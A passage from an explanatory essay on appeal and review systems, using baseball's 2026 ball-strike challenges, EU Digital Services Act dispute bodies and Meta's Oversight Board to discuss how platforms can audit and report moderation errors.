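The same shift could easily happen in an online game. A wrongly banned player will appeal, but when a moderator wrongly clears a cheat, the cheat's opponents may never find out. The moderator can therefore lower their overturn rate by banning fewer people, including fewer cheats. To notice this, the operator has to audit cleared cases as well as bans.

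### Baseball's limited challenges

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls. Camera measurements then determine the call, which is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right.

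Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, an average of 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 (54%), according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

Umpires are much more accurate overall than on the calls players challenge. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found three weeks into the 2026 season that players were challenging 2.6% of ball and strike calls and that 54% of those were overturned, so the system was correcting about 1.4% of all calls. In 2024, umpires called balls on 10.9% of pitches in the strike zone and strikes on 6.3% of pitches outside it, according to Fox Sports' *Teams successful on 52.2% of ball/strike challenges during spring training*. Their overall error rate was therefore between those two figures. At that rate, the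 new system would correct between 13% and 22% of errors. The true share is probably higher, because umpires made fewer errors in 2026.

Many errors stand partly because teams save their challenges. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first inning in which Royals outfielder Starling Marte took a called third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data showed the pitch was outside the zone. The Royals still had both challenges, but Marte did not use one, and the inning ended.

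The stakes affect the overturn rate too. In the spring training trial that Fox Sports describes, teams challenged 6.9% of pitches with a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the batter's turn, and won 44% of those challenges. They challenged 1.9% of first pitches and won 57% of those challenges. People will take a weaker case to review when more depends on it, and a trader with a large position should do the same.

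Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, examined 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. As in tennis, the improvement was mostly on one side. For the most common pitch, the four-seam fastball, they looked at those within three inches of the zone's edge:

| Umpire's error | Average for 2015–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch outside the zone called a strike | 41.9% | 25.0% |
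| Pitch inside the zone called a ball | 15.3% | 15.4% |

For changeups, which are slower pitches, the second kind of error rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Baseball also redefined the strike zone in 2026, so the challenge system may not have caused all of this. After cameras overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust their calls at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the change in their next game. An operator probably can't rely on occasional reversals to produce lasting improvement in its reviewers' decisions.

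The two sides also differed in how often they challenged obvious mistakes. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged it between 19% and 30% of the time and the fielding side between 31% and 65%. Suppose an umpire makes 100 such mistakes against each side, and batters challenge a quarter of them while fielders challenge half. Then 75 mistakes against batters stand but only 50 against fielders, even though the umpire treated both sides equally. The example market could have the same problem if shops with trained staff appealed every bad ruling and most buyers did not appeal.

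Some online systems could replace cash bonds with a quota of challenges like baseball's. If each participant had two free appeals a year and kept an appeal by winning it, a poor participant could object as easily as a rich one. The operator would have to tie the quota to a verified person, or people would open new accounts to get more appeals. Cameras can settle a baseball dispute almost at once, but most online systems have no equivalent. A reviewer judging whether a seller described a scratch honestly, for example, will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

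### Outside review of platforms in Europe

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets social media users in the European Union have a platform's decision reviewed by an independent body that the platform does not choose. The decision may be to remove content, close an account or leave a post up. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that a national regulator certifies each body for up to five years and can revoke the certificate. The body must be financially independent of platforms and users, and its members' pay must not depend on the result. The Commission's list had nine bodies in April 2026. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, certified another in June (*Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified*, 2026).

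Users pay little or nothing to bring a case to a dispute settlement body. The industry group CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) notes that the platform usually pays the body's fee whatever the outcome. A user who loses does not owe the platform's costs, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Users also choose which body to approach, so a body with a reputation for siding with them may attract more cases and fees. The rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

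Most appeals never reach a body outside the platform. The European Commission reports that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) dates these figures to February 2026. The Commission also reports that outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases.

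The caseload has grown since then. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the Dublin-based centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 7,378 of these, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. In the other 2,907, the centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases.

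The resulting overturn rate is 59% if it includes only reviewed cases and 88% if it also includes defaults. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a similar gap for User Rights, the first German body. They work for User Rights and for Tremau, which sells moderation software.

| Body | Decided on the substance | All decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe | 59% against the platform | 88% |
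| User Rights | 72.1% | 84.4% |

The right-hand column counts both bad moderation and failures to send files. Even the 59% depends heavily on who complained. Three civil society groups that report hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre overturned the original decision in 68% of them. Without those cases, its overturn rate would be about 54%.

Defaults are most common in disputes about suspended accounts, where users have the most at stake. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind, but platforms supplied enough material for fewer than 150 decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review. If platforms are more likely to supply material when the violation is clear, 35% understates the share of suspensions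 the centre would overturn if it could review them all.

Platforms also often do not carry out rulings for the user. User Rights found that platforms handled the content as it had recommended in 64.9% of cases, but the figure was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time with TikTok, 53% with LinkedIn and less than 7% with Meta. Appeals Centre Europe does not receive consistent data on compliance. It had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the civil society groups' cases and knew of only a handful that they had carried out.

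### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created an outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians from around the world. The Board and the Article 21 bodies have almost opposite strengths.

| | Article 21 bodies | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | A national regulator | Meta, through a charter |
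| Who pays | The platform, usually case by case | A trust that Meta funds |
| Who picks the cases | Users | The Board, from users' appeals and Meta's referrals |
| Volume | Over 10,000 decisions in a year at Appeals Centre Europe alone | Just over 50 decisions in 2023, from about 400,000 appeals |
| Force | Not binding | Binding on Meta for the content in the case, unless carrying it out would break the law |

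Because a trust funds the Board, Meta can't easily punish it for a particular ruling, but Meta decides whether to add more money when the trust runs low. The Board's advice on Meta's wider policies isn't binding. An ordinary user has almost no chance of a hearing, because the Board chooses cases that raise questions affecting many people.

A non-binding ruling that is open to everyone may help individuals more than a binding one that few people can get. If 10,000 people used an Article 21 body and 7% got what they wanted, it would help 700 people, while the Board decides about 50 cases a year. But one Board decision can lead Meta to treat thousands of similar posts differently. A large platform could use both kinds of review, as long as nobody treats the Board's few dozen selected cases as a measure of the platform's everyday accuracy.

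Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes, so some of its money came indirectly from Meta. Its results show no obvious favouritism towards Meta. When users complained about harmful posts that a platform had left up, the centre ruled against Meta's Instagram 71% of the time, more often than against TikTok (63%) or YouTube (53%). Users chose which cases to bring, so the comparison is only a rough check.

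### How to run a random audit

None of these bodies can tell a platform how many mistakes it makes, because users choose the disputes or the Board selects them for their importance. An operator can estimate its error rate with an audit like this:

1. Draw cases at random from all closed decisions, including those that nobody appealed.
2. Give the original evidence to two reviewers who did not work on the case. Hide the first ruling and each reviewer's answer from the other.
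3. If the reviewers disagree with each other or with the original ruling, send the case to a third, more experienced person.
4. Correct confirmed errors where possible, and publish the rate with its margin.

Rare decisions need a larger sample. If 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions closed somebody's account, a random 400 would include only about eight of them. The operator could instead check 200 closures and 200 other decisions. Suppose 30 of the closures and 9 of the others turn out to be wrong, which is 15% and 4.5%. The overall error rate is then

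0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 4.5% = 4.7%.

Simply dividing 39 errors by 400 cases would give almost 10%, because the sample contains far more closures than the system does.

Auditors also make mistakes, and when wrong decisions are rare, those mistakes can greatly distort the measured error rate. Suppose auditors catch 80% of wrong decisions but also mark 3% of correct ones as wrong. If the true error rate is 2.6%, they will report 5%. More than half of the decisions they mark as wrong would be correct, which is why the third reviewer is important.

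The auditors also need to know the exact rule. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) reconstructed an automated strike zone whose published rules left some details open. The reconstruction matched 98.6% of the machine's calls when it counted a strike if any part of the ball touched the zone, but only 93.0% when it required the whole ball to be inside. An auditor who chose the second reading would have reported a 7% error rate for a machine that was applying its rule almost perfectly.

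### What to publish

A single accuracy figure can hide most of these problems, so an operator should publish at least five measures, each with the number of cases it is based on.

- **Error rate by type, from random audits.** Wrongful bans and missed cheats need separate figures, as do wrong rulings against buyers and against sellers. The overturn rate is useful next to these, along with the share of estimated errors that appeals corrected.
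- **Time to decision.** An average hides the slowest cases. Appeals Centre Europe's 65 days covers disputes that took anywhere from two weeks to three months, so the median and the slowest tenth would tell users more.
- **Differences between groups of participants.** Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections, an honour for leading players, generally got a smaller strike zone than other batters, which helped them. Lee and colleagues found that the gap narrowed under the challenge system. A market could compare newcomers with established traders, or people who write in different languages. Such comparisons need large samples. With 400 cases from each group, an operator could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 8%, but with 1,000 from each it could.
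- **Agreement between reviewers.** Raw agreement looks impressive when nearly every decision is right. If two reviewers each mark 5% of cases as wrong at random, they will still agree 90.5% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*)/(1 − *chance agreement*). If the reviewers actually agree on 93% of cases, kappa is only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
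- **Compliance with rulings.** The operator should count how often the losing side, including the operator itself, did what the ruling required, and how long that took. Default rulings need their own line.

An outsider should draw the audit sample or at least be able to check it, because an operator that picks its own cases can leave out the embarrassing ones. Outsiders can also collect cases themselves. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, examined 301 reports of illegal content, 134 complaints to platforms and 50 proceedings before outside bodies. Such a sample can show where the procedure fails, but it is not random, so it cannot establish a platform's error rate.

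### Delay and lost finality

Appeals take little time when a machine can settle them immediately. A baseball challenge took an average of 13.8 seconds in the spring trial, so 4.35 challenges add about a minute to a game. Checking every pitch would correct more errors, but people don't necessarily want that. *Inside Baseball* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% preferred human umpires alone and 23% wanted full automation. Players and managers also strongly preferred challenges.

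The harm done by a 65-day wait for an appeal depends on what is withheld. The lost interest on the price of a $300 camera is only about $2.67 at 5% a year. But a seller whose account stays closed loses two months of sales, and a post about an election may be worthless by the time it is restored. The operator therefore has to decide which restrictions to keep during the appeal. For example, it could let a player accused of cheating continue to play while it holds back any prize money, but it should probably keep a suspected fraudster from taking new orders.

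More review does not always reduce errors. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and 400 of 1,000 appealed rulings are wrong. The reviewer corrects 360 of those but also reverses 60 of the 600 correct ones, which leaves 100 wrong rulings. If all 1,000 cases then go to a second, equally accurate reviewer, that reviewer corrects 90 errors and creates 90 new ones. In general, a reviewer with accuracy *a* reduces errors only if the share of wrong rulings among the cases they receive is greater than 1 − *a*.

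A second appeal is worth the delay only if the next reviewer is more accurate, sees better evidence, or mainly hears cases where the decision is still likely to be wrong.

Participants also need to know when a result is final. A seller who might have to return the $300 at any time cannot safely spend it, and a prediction market would struggle to recover winnings that traders have withdrawn. For ordinary disputes, the example market could allow one appeal within 14 days of the ruling. If an audit later found an error, the winner would keep the money and the operator would compensate the loser. Fraud needs an exception because it can take years to discover, as it did at UltimateBet.
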